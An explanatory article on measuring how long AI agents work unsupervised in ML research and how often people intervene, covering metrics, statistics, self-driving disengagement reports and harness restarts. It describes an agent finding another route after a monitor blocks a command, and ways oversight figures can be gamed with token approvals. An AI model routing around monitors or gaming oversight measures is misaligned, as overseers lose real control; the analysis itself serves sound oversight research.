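# How long AI agents work unsupervised in machine-learning research, and how often humans step in

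## What counts as an unsupervised run and a human touchpoint

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. In machine-learning (ML) research, the tools let it edit training code, start jobs on graphics processors and read the results. Some agents now do this for hours while the researcher who set the goal is in a meeting or asleep. People who study the practice ask how long an agent works without a person acting, and how much time passes between one human action and the next. The answers depend heavily on what counts as a single run and what counts as a person acting.

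### One working day

The following case is invented but ordinary. At 9:00 a researcher asks an agent to lower a small language model's validation loss (its error on text kept out of training) without slowing training. The agent opens the training script, changes the learning-rate schedule, launches a forty-minute job, waits, reads the loss curve and tries another schedule. At 11:30, when the agent is on its third schedule, the researcher checks in, interrupts it, writes that the order of the training data deserves more attention, and leaves. The agent launches a second agent to check the data-loading code for bugs and continues its own experiments. By 14:00 the record of the work is too long for the model to read at once, so the agent writes a handover note and stops, and a script opens a fresh record with the note at the top. At 16:20 the agent has two promising settings and asks which to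 use for a full-size run. The researcher sees the question at 17:00 and answers it.

Each single action in this story, such as an edit or a job launch, is a step. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops because it has finished, has asked a question or has met an interruption. The day holds three of them: 9:00 to 11:30, 11:30 to 14:00, and 14:00 to 16:20. A session is one continuous record of exchanges with the agent, made up of one or more turns, and here there are two, one on each side of 14:00. The second session began as a restart, because a script opened it and no person decided anything. That script belongs to the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and rules for stopping or continuing. The agent that checked the data-loading code is a subagent. Everything that descends from the 9:00 instruction, including both sessions and the subagent,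 forms one chain. (One could argue that the 11:30 message starts a new chain. Here it does not, since the goal stayed the same and the agent kept its code and results.)

A human touchpoint is any moment at which a person instructs, approves, answers, corrects, interrupts or reviews the agent. This chain has three, at 9:00, 11:30 and 17:00, so the touchpoint spacing is two and a half hours and then five and a half. The longest turn lasted two and a half hours, so a log of turns would not show the five and a half hours in which no person acted. Step counts do not measure elapsed time either, because a single step can include a forty-minute training job, and ML agents spend much of the day waiting for jobs.

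Published sources differ on where a turn ends. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies usage records from the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and from its public API (the interface through which customers' own software calls the model). It ends a turn when the agent stops, as above. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, published on the software vendor's research blog, defines a turn as a sequence of consecutive command-line interactions bounded by human input. Read literally, that definition would not end a turn at the 14:00 restart, and the agent's work from 11:30 to 16:20 would count as one stretch of nearly five hours if the log linked the two sessions.

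Usage records often contain nothing that links the parts of a chain. Anthropic can follow whole workflows in Claude Code, its own product, but it cannot reliably link separate API requests from a customer's software into sessions, so it analysed each tool call in that traffic separately. The chain is the unit that tracks a person's absence, but it is also the hardest to reconstruct from usage records.

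Touchpoints also have to be counted per chain, not per person. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's own researchers use agents, describes people running coding agents in concurrent sessions throughout the day and tracks how many of them run four or more at once, counting subagents. If a researcher rotates among four agents, turning to a different one every ten minutes, she is busy all day but each agent goes forty minutes between contacts.

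### Kinds of touchpoint

An instruction sets or changes the agent's goal. Prior approval is permission a person gives before an action. Claude Code asks for approval before every action by default, but a user can switch to automatic approval, and that one decision then covers hundreds of steps. An answer responds to a question from the agent. An interruption comes while the agent is in the middle of a turn. In a review afterwards, a person checks finished work, such as the changed code, a table of results or a transcript.

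Anthropic found that long-standing Claude Code users approve fewer actions one by one than newcomers do, but interrupt more often. Whether oversight appears to fall or rise with experience therefore depends on which of the two is counted. Review after the run is the kind of touchpoint most likely to be missed. If a researcher reads the agent's code in another program the next morning, the agent's session contains no record of it. Anthropic warns that an agent that looks autonomous from the API may have human review downstream that the company cannot observe.

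A study can also overcount human involvement. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether a person had any part in each tool call, and checked a sample by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Many transcripts contain text that a person wrote even though nobody is steering the agent, such as a user's message that the agent is moderating. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

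An intervention is a touchpoint at which a person changes or stops work already under way, so the invented day has only one, at 11:30. Sources use the word differently and count interventions over different units. Anthropic has published an average number of interventions per session, while OpenAI gives the share of tasks that involved at least one. Neither figure gives the time between interventions.

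It also matters whether the agent stopped on its own or a human interrupted it. Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions in Claude Code and used Claude to group the reasons for stopping.

| Why the agent stopped itself | Share | Why a person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
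| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The person had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | The person wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The 16:20 question in the invented day belongs in the top left cell. The credentials row shows that a stop may have little to do with the model's ability, since a user who grants access in advance gets longer turns from the same agent. The two 7% rows on the right cover people who took over without complaint, so an interruption is weak evidence that the agent had gone wrong. These records come overwhelmingly from software engineering, and the mix in ML research could well differ. For example, an agent waiting on a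 forty-minute job looks much like one that has hung.

A run can also stop without the agent or the researcher choosing to stop it, because the harness reaches a time or spending limit or the machine crashes. When the agent does choose to stop, the stop becomes a touchpoint only if somebody responds. If the agent asks a question at 22:00 and the researcher answers at 8:00, ten hours pass with no human contact and no work. Anthropic considers agent-initiated stops an important kind of oversight, though it acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. It also says that a deployed agent's autonomy depends on the model, the user and the product design together, which is a good reason not to treat run length as a property of the model alone.

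### "Unsupervised" means that no person acted

"Unsupervised" here means that no person is supervising the run, though software may check every step. An automated monitor screens every action of the agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform before the action takes effect, and only a small number of flagged cases reach a human, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a news report on figures that Anthropic released in September 2026. If such a monitor blocks a command and the agent finds another route, the run still contains no touchpoint. If the monitor passes the case to a security analyst who reads the transcript, that reading is a touchpoint, even if the researcher who set the goal never hears of it.

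Time a person spends watching closely without intervening also counts as unsupervised, because no session log records it. Anthropic interprets the rising interruption rate among experienced users as a sign of such active monitoring, and argues that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. This interpretation is plausible for someone with the terminal open, but less so for the researcher who was out of the room from 11:30 to 17:00, and we can't distinguish the two cases from a log of interruptions.

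### Why people want these figures

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) makes the fullest case for measuring how long agents work unsupervised and how often humans step in. It starts from uncertainty about how far AI has already automated AI research and development, and what the consequences will be. Existing data are mostly benchmark scores, which show what models can do under test conditions but little about what laboratories let them do. A company needs to know whether human review is keeping up with what its agents produce, and a government may have to decide whether to require a minimum level of human involvement.

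Their framework separates several things that talk of "human oversight" tends to run together. An actor has oversight of the research process to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it. Oversight capacity is the ability to do this, and includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is how much of it actually takes place, which can fall well short of capacity if an organisation is careless or wants to save money. Oversight demand is how much the process needs. The quantity they care about most is a difference:

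oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

They study changes in demand and leave its absolute level open, because different actors would trade safety against cost and speed in different ways.

In the invented day, demand for oversight rises with every experiment the agent completes, since each one produces code and conclusions that could be wrong. The researcher's capacity for oversight depends on whether she still knows the data-loading code well enough to spot a bug in it. The oversight she achieves is whatever she checks at 11:30, at 17:00 and afterwards. Chan and colleagues list ways automation could widen or narrow the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. Agents work fast and produce more to review, and researchers who no longer do the hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge needed to catch errors. Other effects could narrow the gap: agents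 leave extensive logs that make their work easier to audit than a colleague's, automation can free researchers' time for checking, and more capable systems may make fewer mistakes. The gap could therefore be small even with an interval of five and a half hours, if the agent is reliable and the researcher reviews its work carefully the next morning.

Developers have begun to publish their own figures. OpenAI says the law should require companies to publicly track their systems' progress towards improving themselves, and that the field needs shared standards of measurement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much of the research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and where computing power goes. To measure AI's share of the research, Anthropic uses a scale from the research group Epoch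 AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy and defines its levels by the human's role. At the level called "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the output. The definition doesn't specify how long the AI works between checks, so two projects could both be at "leads" even if a person checks every twenty minutes in one and every two days in the other.

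Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, from benchmark performance and staff surveys to headcount and the share of research spending that goes to computing. None of them is run length or touchpoint spacing. Benchmark performance includes the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a stated probability, measured by the time a skilled human needs. An agent may take far less or far more time on the same task. Two of the other metrics come closest to measuring run length or touchpoint spacing.

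One proposed measure is researcher time allocation. Software would classify what is on each researcher's screen, with categories such as directing coding assistants, reviewing AI output and monitoring experiments, and the company would report the average and median share of time that each takes. This would show how much time people spend on oversight, but not how that time is spread across the day. Suppose a researcher spends one hour of an eight-hour day reviewing an agent's work. The agent runs unseen for seven hours if she does it all at the end, but for no more than thirty-five minutes at a time if she checks in for five minutes twelve times, at even intervals. The reported share is 12.5% either way. The underlying records would presumably include times, so a company could work out the spacing if it linked each review to a particular chain, but the proposed summary omits it.

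The other is a list of AI permissions, which covers the actions agents may take and the human approval each requires. These actions include changing production code, starting training runs and deploying models. Such a list would show where a touchpoint has to occur. If a large training run needs a signature, no chain should get past that point without a person. The list would not show how long an agent can work before reaching that point, which could be minutes or days, or how often people look in when they don't have to. Chan and colleagues add that documented permissions may differ from practice, because staff may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without much thought.

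That last kind of approval still counts as a touchpoint, but Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, call approval without comprehension meaningless. Of the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published, they consider the intervention rate the closest to a measure of whether staff understand the work, but still inadequate, because it doesn't distinguish a researcher who read the code and saw the flaw from one who disliked the result and told the agent to try again. They propose testing understanding directly by having independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help.

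## The candidate measures and their arithmetic

Every measure of how long agents work alone or how often people step in is a count, a duration or a ratio, so the arithmetic is simple. But each measure also depends on things that have little to do with how well the agent works by itself, such as GPU speed or the researcher's patience.

Suppose that on the invented day the main agent ran eight forty-minute training jobs, one at a time, and did nothing else while they ran. It made 180 tool calls and wrote 90,000 tokens, the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. The subagent worked for one hour. The researcher spent ten minutes on the 9:00 instruction, five on the 11:30 message, and fifteen on reading and answering the question at 17:00.

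| Measure | Formula | The invented day |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock length | end time − start time | 7 h 20 min |
| Active time | wall-clock length − time spent only waiting | 2 h |
| Steps | number of tool calls | 180 |
| Tokens | tokens written, or tokens written and read | 90,000 written |
| Interventions per turn | interventions ÷ turns | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 |
| Interventions per session | interventions ÷ sessions | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |
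| Interventions per agent-hour | interventions ÷ hours worked by all agents | 1 ÷ 8.33 = 0.12 |
| Mean touchpoint spacing | (last touchpoint − first touchpoint) ÷ (number of touchpoints − 1) | 8 h ÷ 2 = 4 h |
| Share of tasks finished with no intervention | finished tasks without an intervention ÷ all finished tasks | 0 of 1, once it finishes |
| Agent-hours per human-hour | hours worked by all agents ÷ hours spent by people | 8.33 ÷ 0.5 = 16.7 |

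The lengths, steps, tokens, turns and sessions here are the main agent's. The agent-hours include the subagent.

### What moves each measure besides autonomy

Training jobs take up most of the wall-clock time here. If each job took 80 minutes, the same agent making the same decisions would need 12 hours and 40 minutes. A queue for a shared cluster lengthens runs in the same way.

Active time removes that effect, but it doesn't reliably show how long a mistake can go unnoticed. If the agent introduces a bug at 9:10 and then waits forty minutes for a job, the bug wastes forty minutes of computing, but active time doesn't increase. Active time also shrinks as models generate text faster, so a newer model could do more work alone and still have a lower active time.

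The number of steps depends little on hardware speed and much more on the design of the harness. An agent that checks on a forty-minute job once a minute takes forty steps, while an agent whose harness wakes it when the job ends takes one. Similarly, an agent can make ten edits with ten tool calls or with a single script.

Token counts are a reasonable measure of cost but a weak measure of independence. They rise when the model is wordier, and they depend heavily on whether they include what the model reads, because a harness typically sends the model the whole record again at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the final record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read about five million tokens in total.

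If the interventions are interruptions, interventions per turn can't exceed one, because an interruption ends the turn it falls in. The ratio is then the share of turns that a person cut short. Someone who makes one large request will score differently from someone who makes ten small ones, even if both correct the agent equally often. Interventions per session falls whenever a script opens another session. The rate per agent-hour doesn't depend on how work is divided into turns or sessions, but it has the earlier problem with waiting. With eighty-minute jobs, the day's rate drops from 0.12 to 0.07. Launching more subagents also lowers it.

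Mean touchpoint spacing depends only on when the first and last touchpoints occur and how many touchpoints there are. If the researcher had looked in at 9:05 instead of 11:30, the mean would still be four hours, although the agent would then have gone nearly eight hours without her.

The share of tasks finished with no intervention depends on the size of a task. If interventions arrive at random at a constant rate, then

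share with no intervention = e^(−rate × task length)

At one intervention per ten hours, 90% of one-hour tasks finish without one, but only 45% of eight-hour tasks do. A researcher could double this percentage by splitting each eight-hour task into eight one-hour tasks. The calculation also leaves out tasks that people abandon halfway, which are probably the ones that went worst.

Agent-hours per human-hour comes closest to what an employer would want to know, but both the numerator and the denominator are unreliable. An agent that runs all night without making progress still adds eight hours to the numerator. The denominator should include the time the researcher spends thinking about the results on the way home, but logs don't record it.

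### Which average to take

Suppose a person corrects an agent several times in quick succession and then goes to lunch. Her contacts leave nine gaps of 1 minute and one gap of 91 minutes. The median gap is 1 minute and the mean is 100 ÷ 10 = 10 minutes. Yet 91 of the 100 minutes fall in the long gap, so a randomly chosen minute of agent work is very likely to be one in which the person is away for an hour and a half. The time-weighted mean captures this by giving each gap a weight equal to its length:

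time-weighted mean = sum of squared gaps ÷ sum of gaps = (9 × 1² + 91²) ÷ 100 = 82.9 minutes

Bus passengers know the effect. When buses bunch together, most people arrive at the stop during one of the long gaps, and their wait is longer than the average interval would suggest. An equivalent formula shows where the difference comes from:

time-weighted mean = mean + variance ÷ mean = 10 + 729 ÷ 10 = 82.9 minutes

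The two means are equal only if all the gaps are equal. The difference between them grows as a person's attention becomes more uneven, and attention to agents is likely to be very uneven.

The right average depends on the question. The median describes the typical pause between two messages. The mean is the right one for planning staff time, because 1,000 hours of agent work at a mean of ten minutes per gap means 6,000 contacts. The time-weighted mean is the right one for assessing the risk that an error goes unseen. If an error is equally likely at any minute, the expected time until a person next makes contact is half the time-weighted mean, or about 41 minutes, though that person may still miss the error. With ten equal gaps of ten minutes, the expected time would be five minutes. None of these averages can be calculated from another, so a reader given only the median can't tell whether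 there were long absences.

### Runs that have not ended

Some runs will still be going when a study of run lengths stops collecting data. For example, three of five gaps between touchpoints might end after 1, 2 and 5 hours, when a person makes contact. The fourth might still be open after 3 hours, when its log file breaks off, and the fifth after 8 hours, when the study closes. Statisticians call the last two gaps censored, because their true lengths are known only to be at least 3 and at least 8 hours.

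Dropping the censored gaps gives a mean of 2 hours 40 minutes and a median of 2 hours. Treating them as if they ended when the record did gives a mean of 3 hours 48 minutes and a median of 3 hours. Both methods underestimate the gaps' length. Dropping them underestimates it more, because a long gap is more likely than a short one to be still open when the record ends.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for trials in which some patients are still alive at the end, keeps each incomplete gap in the calculation for as long as it was under observation. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, starts with a share of 1 and updates it each time a gap ends:

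new share still without contact = old share × (1 − gaps ending now ÷ gaps still under observation)

After 1 hour, one of five gaps has ended, so the share still running is 0.8. After 2 hours, one of the remaining four ends, and the share falls to 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6. The gap with the broken log leaves the count at 3 hours without changing the share. At 5 hours, one of the two remaining gaps ends, and the share falls to 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3. This is the first time the share is below one half, so the estimated median is 5 hours, compared with 2 or 3 hours from the cruder methods. Five gaps are far too few for a serious estimate, but the correction always raises the median.

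The share never reaches zero in this example because the longest gap never ended. The mean therefore depends on an assumption about what happens after 8 hours. If contacts arrive at a constant rate, the estimated mean is the total observed time divided by the number of gaps that ended, which here is 19 ÷ 3, or 6 hours 20 minutes.

All this requires that the reason observation of a gap ends is unrelated to how long the gap would have lasted. A closing date set in advance meets that condition, but a harness that shuts down agents that appear stuck violates it, because a person might soon have checked on those agents.

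Anyone measuring the time until a person interrupts also has to decide how to count the many runs in which the agent finishes first. Treating those runs as censored estimates how long agents would go without interruption if they never finished, which is seldom what anyone wants to know. It is simpler to report, for each hour after the start, the shares of runs that a person has interrupted, that have finished, and that are still going.

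A study that samples all the runs in progress at a given moment, such as noon, will also over-represent long runs, because a longer run is more likely to be in progress at that moment.

### One person with several agents

The forty-minute gaps of the researcher who rotates among four agents are one case of a general rule for strict rotation:

spacing for each agent = number of agents × spacing of the person's contacts

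If she supervises twelve agents and still makes one contact every ten minutes, each agent goes two hours between contacts. Her own activity log looks the same in both cases.

Strict rotation is also a generous assumption. If one of the twelve agents asks so many questions that it takes every second contact, the other eleven share three contacts an hour, and each waits an average of 3 hours 40 minutes between contacts. An agent that never asks for help gets the least attention, whether or not it needs help.

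Robotics researchers were already working on a version of this problem in the early 2000s, when they asked how many robots one person could direct. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, begin with neglect. A robot becomes less effective the longer its user ignores it, and its neglect time is the time until its effectiveness drops below an acceptable threshold. They combine neglect time with interaction effort, which is roughly the time the user needs for each contact:

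robot attention demand = interaction effort ÷ (interaction effort + neglect time)

fan-out = 1 ÷ robot attention demand = (interaction effort + neglect time) ÷ interaction effort

Fan-out estimates how many robots one person can operate at once. Suppose the researcher needs 10 minutes per contact and each agent works usefully for 30 minutes after she turns away (its neglect time). Her fan-out is (30 + 10) ÷ 10 = 4. To keep twelve agents productive, each would need a neglect time of 110 minutes. If she takes on twelve anyway, each agent does 40 minutes of useful work in every two hours and spends the other 80 idle or going wrong. The time between touchpoints has tripled from 40 minutes to 120, but each agent's neglect time is still 30 minutes.

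Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use a slightly different quantity called activity time. It runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. A robot whose user is watching in case it overshoots is active but not neglected, so activity time includes some of the close watching that session logs can't detect. Their formula is

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

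which amounts to agent-hours per human-hour, provided that only effective agent-hours count.

The researchers switched to activity time because their first attempt to measure neglect time had failed. They had placed a simulated robot at a random spot, given it a random goal and timed it until it got there or got stuck. These times were consistently longer than users left robots alone in practice. Users saw dead ends coming and redirected the robot early, or didn't trust it to handle small obstacles and gave it closer goals. A test that times an AI agent until it fails could overestimate the real time between touchpoints for the same reasons.

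Olsen and Wood then held races in which eight people each steered a fleet of simulated robots through mazes in search of targets. The most capable robots planned their own way around nearby obstacles. They stayed active for an average of 14.4 units of time per command when the obstacle density was 35%, and 24.2 units when it was 22%. Fan-out rose from 5.1 to 9.1 at the lower density, entirely because the maze was easier, since the robots were identical.

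Speed was similarly misleading. For robots that bounced off obstacles, activity time was 13.5 units at the lowest speed but 4.0 at five times that speed, and fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6. A slow robot takes longer to need help. Olsen and Goodrich had warned that a designer can raise a robot's neglect tolerance just by slowing it down, one reason they also wanted a measure of task effectiveness. Slow training jobs similarly lengthen an ML agent's wall-clock run.

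Interaction time grows with the number of robots, because the user has to decide which one needs attention and then recall what it was doing. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that this recall is the largest contributor to an upper limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. Likewise, if supervising twelve AI agents lengthens each contact from ten minutes to fifteen, each agent goes three hours between contacts. Olsen and Goodrich also treat reprogramming a robot as a form of interaction. By that standard, a week spent building the harness for a weekend-long run counts toward the human-hours.

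Whether work is "effective" is harder to establish for an ML agent than for a robot in a maze. Olsen and Wood could treat any moving robot as making progress, because moving always brought their simulated robots closer to the goal. Olsen and Goodrich point out, though, that a robot can approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end. An agent that spends six hours tuning a model against a validation set contaminated with training data would look productive by every measure above.

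### California's disengagement reports

For about ten years, companies that tested self-driving cars on California's public roads had to file an annual count of disengagements. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take immediate control. Each company also reported its autonomous miles. Dividing those miles by the number of disengagements gives mean touchpoint spacing, measured in distance instead of time.

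The figure soon became a way to compare companies. Waymo (2019) announced that its rate had fallen by half, to 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2018, or one every 11,017 miles. Waymo has also said that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology, in a tweet quoted by the law firm Fenwick in *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*.

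Apple's reported disengagement rate fell sharply when the company changed what it counted. AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage for safety more frequently by design* (2019) quotes the company's letter to the state. From April 2017 to June 2018, Apple's cars drove 24,604 autonomous miles with 40,198 takeovers by drivers and 36,359 disengagements by the software, a combined rate of about three per mile. From July 2018 the company reported only "Important Disengagements", those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. It then counted 28 in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles, so the average distance between reported events grew more than six-thousandfold. The cars may well have improved too, but the two sets of figures can't show by how much. As MacRumors noted in *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019), each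 company decided for itself what to count.

The choice of route also affected the disengagement rate. *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements* (2020), a blog post on vehicle safety, contrasts circling an empty block at 4 a.m. in fine weather with crossing Pittsburgh's 446 bridges in a blizzard. A company that began to test in rain would probably see its rate get worse even as its technology improved. Bryant Walker Smith, an expert on self-driving cars, said he would exploit this by driving lots of easy freeway miles in California and doing his real testing elsewhere, according to Stanford CIS's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy*. Kyle Vogt, co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, argued that the metric was pushing companies towards easier environments, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving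 Cars Is Broken*.

The blog post's most serious concern is that the score depends on how test drivers behave. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt gets a worse score than one that tells them to wait. In one hypothetical case, a car is about to run a red light late at night with no traffic around, and the driver lets it because a takeover would worsen the score. Filtering the takeovers afterwards can also distort the score. Leaving out a takeover at the end of the working day makes sense, but if a company counts only those where a simulation predicts a collision, a case in which the car would have missed a pedestrian by an inch is not counted.

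California dropped the reports in April 2026. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* attributes the change to comments that the rule led to overreporting of routine deactivations with no bearing on safety. The replacements include reports of hard braking and of cases where a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the threshold for hard braking as a loss of at least 3 metres per second of speed, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. Sensors can detect this, so companies have less room for interpretation. Test drivers' takeovers must still be reported if they respond to a system failure, and deciding what counts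 as a failure still takes some judgement.

### Approvals that take two seconds

Carmakers wanted few disengagements, but an AI developer could want its touchpoint spacing to look long or short, depending on the audience. To advertise autonomy, it could give its agents long tasks that need no judgement, such as a three-day sweep over learning rates, or not count approvals as touchpoints. To satisfy a regulator or a nervous board, it would assign tasks that need frequent judgement, or count every approval.

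A rule might require a person to make contact with every research agent at least once every half hour. A developer could comply by setting its harness to pause every 24 minutes and display a "Continue" button. During an eight-hour run, the button would appear 19 times, and someone might click it within two seconds each time. The median gap, the mean gap and the time-weighted mean would all be 24 minutes, but the agent would receive at most 38 seconds of human attention between the instruction and the final result. One employee could do this for twelve agents in less than eight minutes a day. A better averaging method would not fix this, because the problem is that these clicks count as touchpoints.

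Agent-hours per human-hour would expose this trick. Eight hours of agent work and 38 seconds of human attention give a ratio of about 760, which is hard to reconcile with careful review every 24 minutes. But a developer could lower the ratio by leaving the approval window open longer, so it is useful only while nobody is trying to manipulate it.

The obvious fix is to count only substantive touchpoints, those at which the person examined the work and could have changed its course. This requires a definition set before the data come in, and a developer must not change it partway through, as Apple did in July 2018. It also requires a record of what the person had on screen and for how long. Such a record can rule out some approvals, since two seconds is too short to read a 400-line code change, but it can't confirm that any approval was substantive, because a window may stay open for ten minutes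 while the person is away.

Refusals give some information about oversight, but 2,000 approvals in a row could mean either that the agent is excellent or that the reviewer has stopped reading. An organisation could tell these apart by planting known errors in some requests and counting how many the reviewer catches. This resembles the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, except that it tests the reviewer's attention during the run rather than their understanding afterwards. The planted errors would have to be rare enough not to waste the reviewer's time, and harmless if missed.

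Self-driving car testing also offers a method for judging single interventions. Waymo replays a takeover in a simulator to see what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. In Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, describes the possible outcomes, which range from needless caution by the driver to a harmless mistake by the car to a crash of some severity. An ML team could do something similar by saving the state of the work at each touchpoint and letting a copy of the agent continue without the person's input. Agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, so the team would need to run several copies for each touchpoint. Each copy might use hours of GPU time, so the team could replay only a sample of touchpoints.

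Replaying shows whether a touchpoint changed the outcome, but not whether the person was paying attention. A researcher who reads everything closely, finds no fault and clicks "Continue" has changed nothing, even though the rule was meant to secure this kind of review. Counting only the touchpoints that changed the outcome would therefore understate a developer's oversight, while counting every click would overstate it. Publishing both counts, with the definition of each, would at least let outsiders see the difference between them.

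## How restarts and chained sessions distort run length

A developer can change its reported run lengths by changing where one session ends and the next begins, even if people interact with the agent at the same times as before. Harnesses move these boundaries constantly, usually for good engineering reasons. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and long tasks soon exceed that limit, so the harness has to shorten the record or start a new one. Harnesses also restart agents after crashes, resume them on a schedule, split work among subagents and send agents back to work when they try to stop. A log may show some of these events as new sessions and omit others entirely.

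In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani considers Anthropic the most open of the companies about this kind of engineering. Anthropic's examples are software projects, not ML research, but an ML agent runs into the same limits.

### Summarising or clearing the context window

Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the window fills, so problems start before it is full. A harness can respond with compaction, which summarises the earlier part of the record so that the same agent can continue from a shorter history. Or it can do a context reset, which clears the window and starts a fresh agent with a handover note. The 14:00 restart in the invented day was a reset. Compaction would have made the day one session instead of two, although the researcher would have done nothing differently and the model would have lost much of the same detail.

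Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes a harness that splits work into separate sessions. In the first session of a task to build a copy of the claude.ai website, the agent listed over 200 features, all marked as failing, and created a progress file. It began each later session with no memory of the earlier ones, so it read these files, made some progress and updated them. Compaction alone had not been enough, because the agent tended to attempt the whole website at once and run out of context halfway through a feature, and then had to guess in the next session what had happened.

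A follow-up post from March 2026 explains why the company later stopped using resets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as the window filled, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix this, but resets did. The problem was largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, so the engineer removed the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. In the session logs, a series of shorter sessions under the old harness would become a single one lasting hours under the new one. The newer model contributed to this change by making the resets unnecessary, but the sessions also got longer because the engineer had removed the rule that used to end them.

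### A restart script and a C compiler

A restart mechanism can be a script of a few lines. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, an account that Anthropic published in February 2026, prints the one he used. It looks up the current version of the code, opens a log file named after that version, and starts Claude Code with a prepared prompt and with permission requests switched off. When the session ends, for whatever reason, the script begins again from the top. Without it, Claude Code would solve part of a problem and then wait for a person. The prompt tells Claude to keep going until the result is perfect, though the loop gives it no alternative. (On one occasion Claude accidentally killed the loop along with itself.)

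Carlini ran 16 of these agents on a shared body of code to write a compiler for the C programming language that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. No agent coordinated the others. Each one claimed a task by writing a small text file, did the work, merged its changes with the other agents' and deleted the file. The script then opened a new session in a fresh container, an isolated environment with nothing left over from the previous session.

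Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, Claude Opus 4.6 read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000-line compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor, though for one of them it relies on GCC, the standard open-source compiler, for a small part of the job. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language and the LLVM compiler tools, found it "more like a competent textbook implementation" than an experimental one, according to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*.

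The same run could be reported as lasting two weeks, under three hours or more than seven months, depending on whether one counts calendar time, the average session or the agents' combined time. Sixteen agents working around the clock for two weeks would put in 5,376 hours, so their combined time was at most 224 days. The average session can't have lasted much more than 2.7 hours, and was probably shorter. It produced about 70,000 tokens, which would take 23 minutes at an assumed speed of 50 tokens per second, and the rest of the time would have gone on reading, compiling and testing.

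None of these measures how long Carlini was absent. He says the agents worked without active human intervention, but that most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the environment that made this possible. He watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, all 16 kept hitting the same bug, fixing it and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled a random selection of most of the kernel with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler, so that different agents would find different bugs. Near the end of the project, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added stricter automatic checks.

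Each of these was a human touchpoint, and at least the last two were interventions. None of them required a message to an agent, so they could all be absent from a session log. The next sessions would start with their usual prompts, but the tests would be different. Carlini doesn't date his changes, so the longest stretch without him is unknown.

### Crashes, schedules and subagents

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that stores each session's record outside the harness. If the harness crashes, a new one loads the record and resumes from the last event. If the container where the agent runs its code fails, the agent gets an error message and can ask for another. In an earlier design, everything shared one container, so a crash that would have ended a run then only interrupts it now. The session's wall-clock length still includes the downtime. If the service is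 down for three hours, the session is three hours longer, though the agent did nothing in that time.

ML research adds a second kind of recovery, because training jobs save copies of the model being trained. If a job fails at step 9,000 and resumes from a copy saved at step 6,000, it repeats 3,000 steps, so the failure makes the run longer. An agent can also go back to a saved state, try a different approach and keep the better result. The hours of all the attempts add up, even though no attempt builds on another. METR's RE-Bench, a set of ML research tasks, similarly splits some agents' time budgets among separate attempts.

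A scheduler can wake an agent that has nothing to do yet. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes a Claude Code feature that repeats a prompt at intervals within a session, for instance to check on a long-running build. If an ML agent wakes every half hour during a twelve-hour training job and spends two minutes reading the loss curve each time, its session lasts twelve hours but it works for only 48 minutes.

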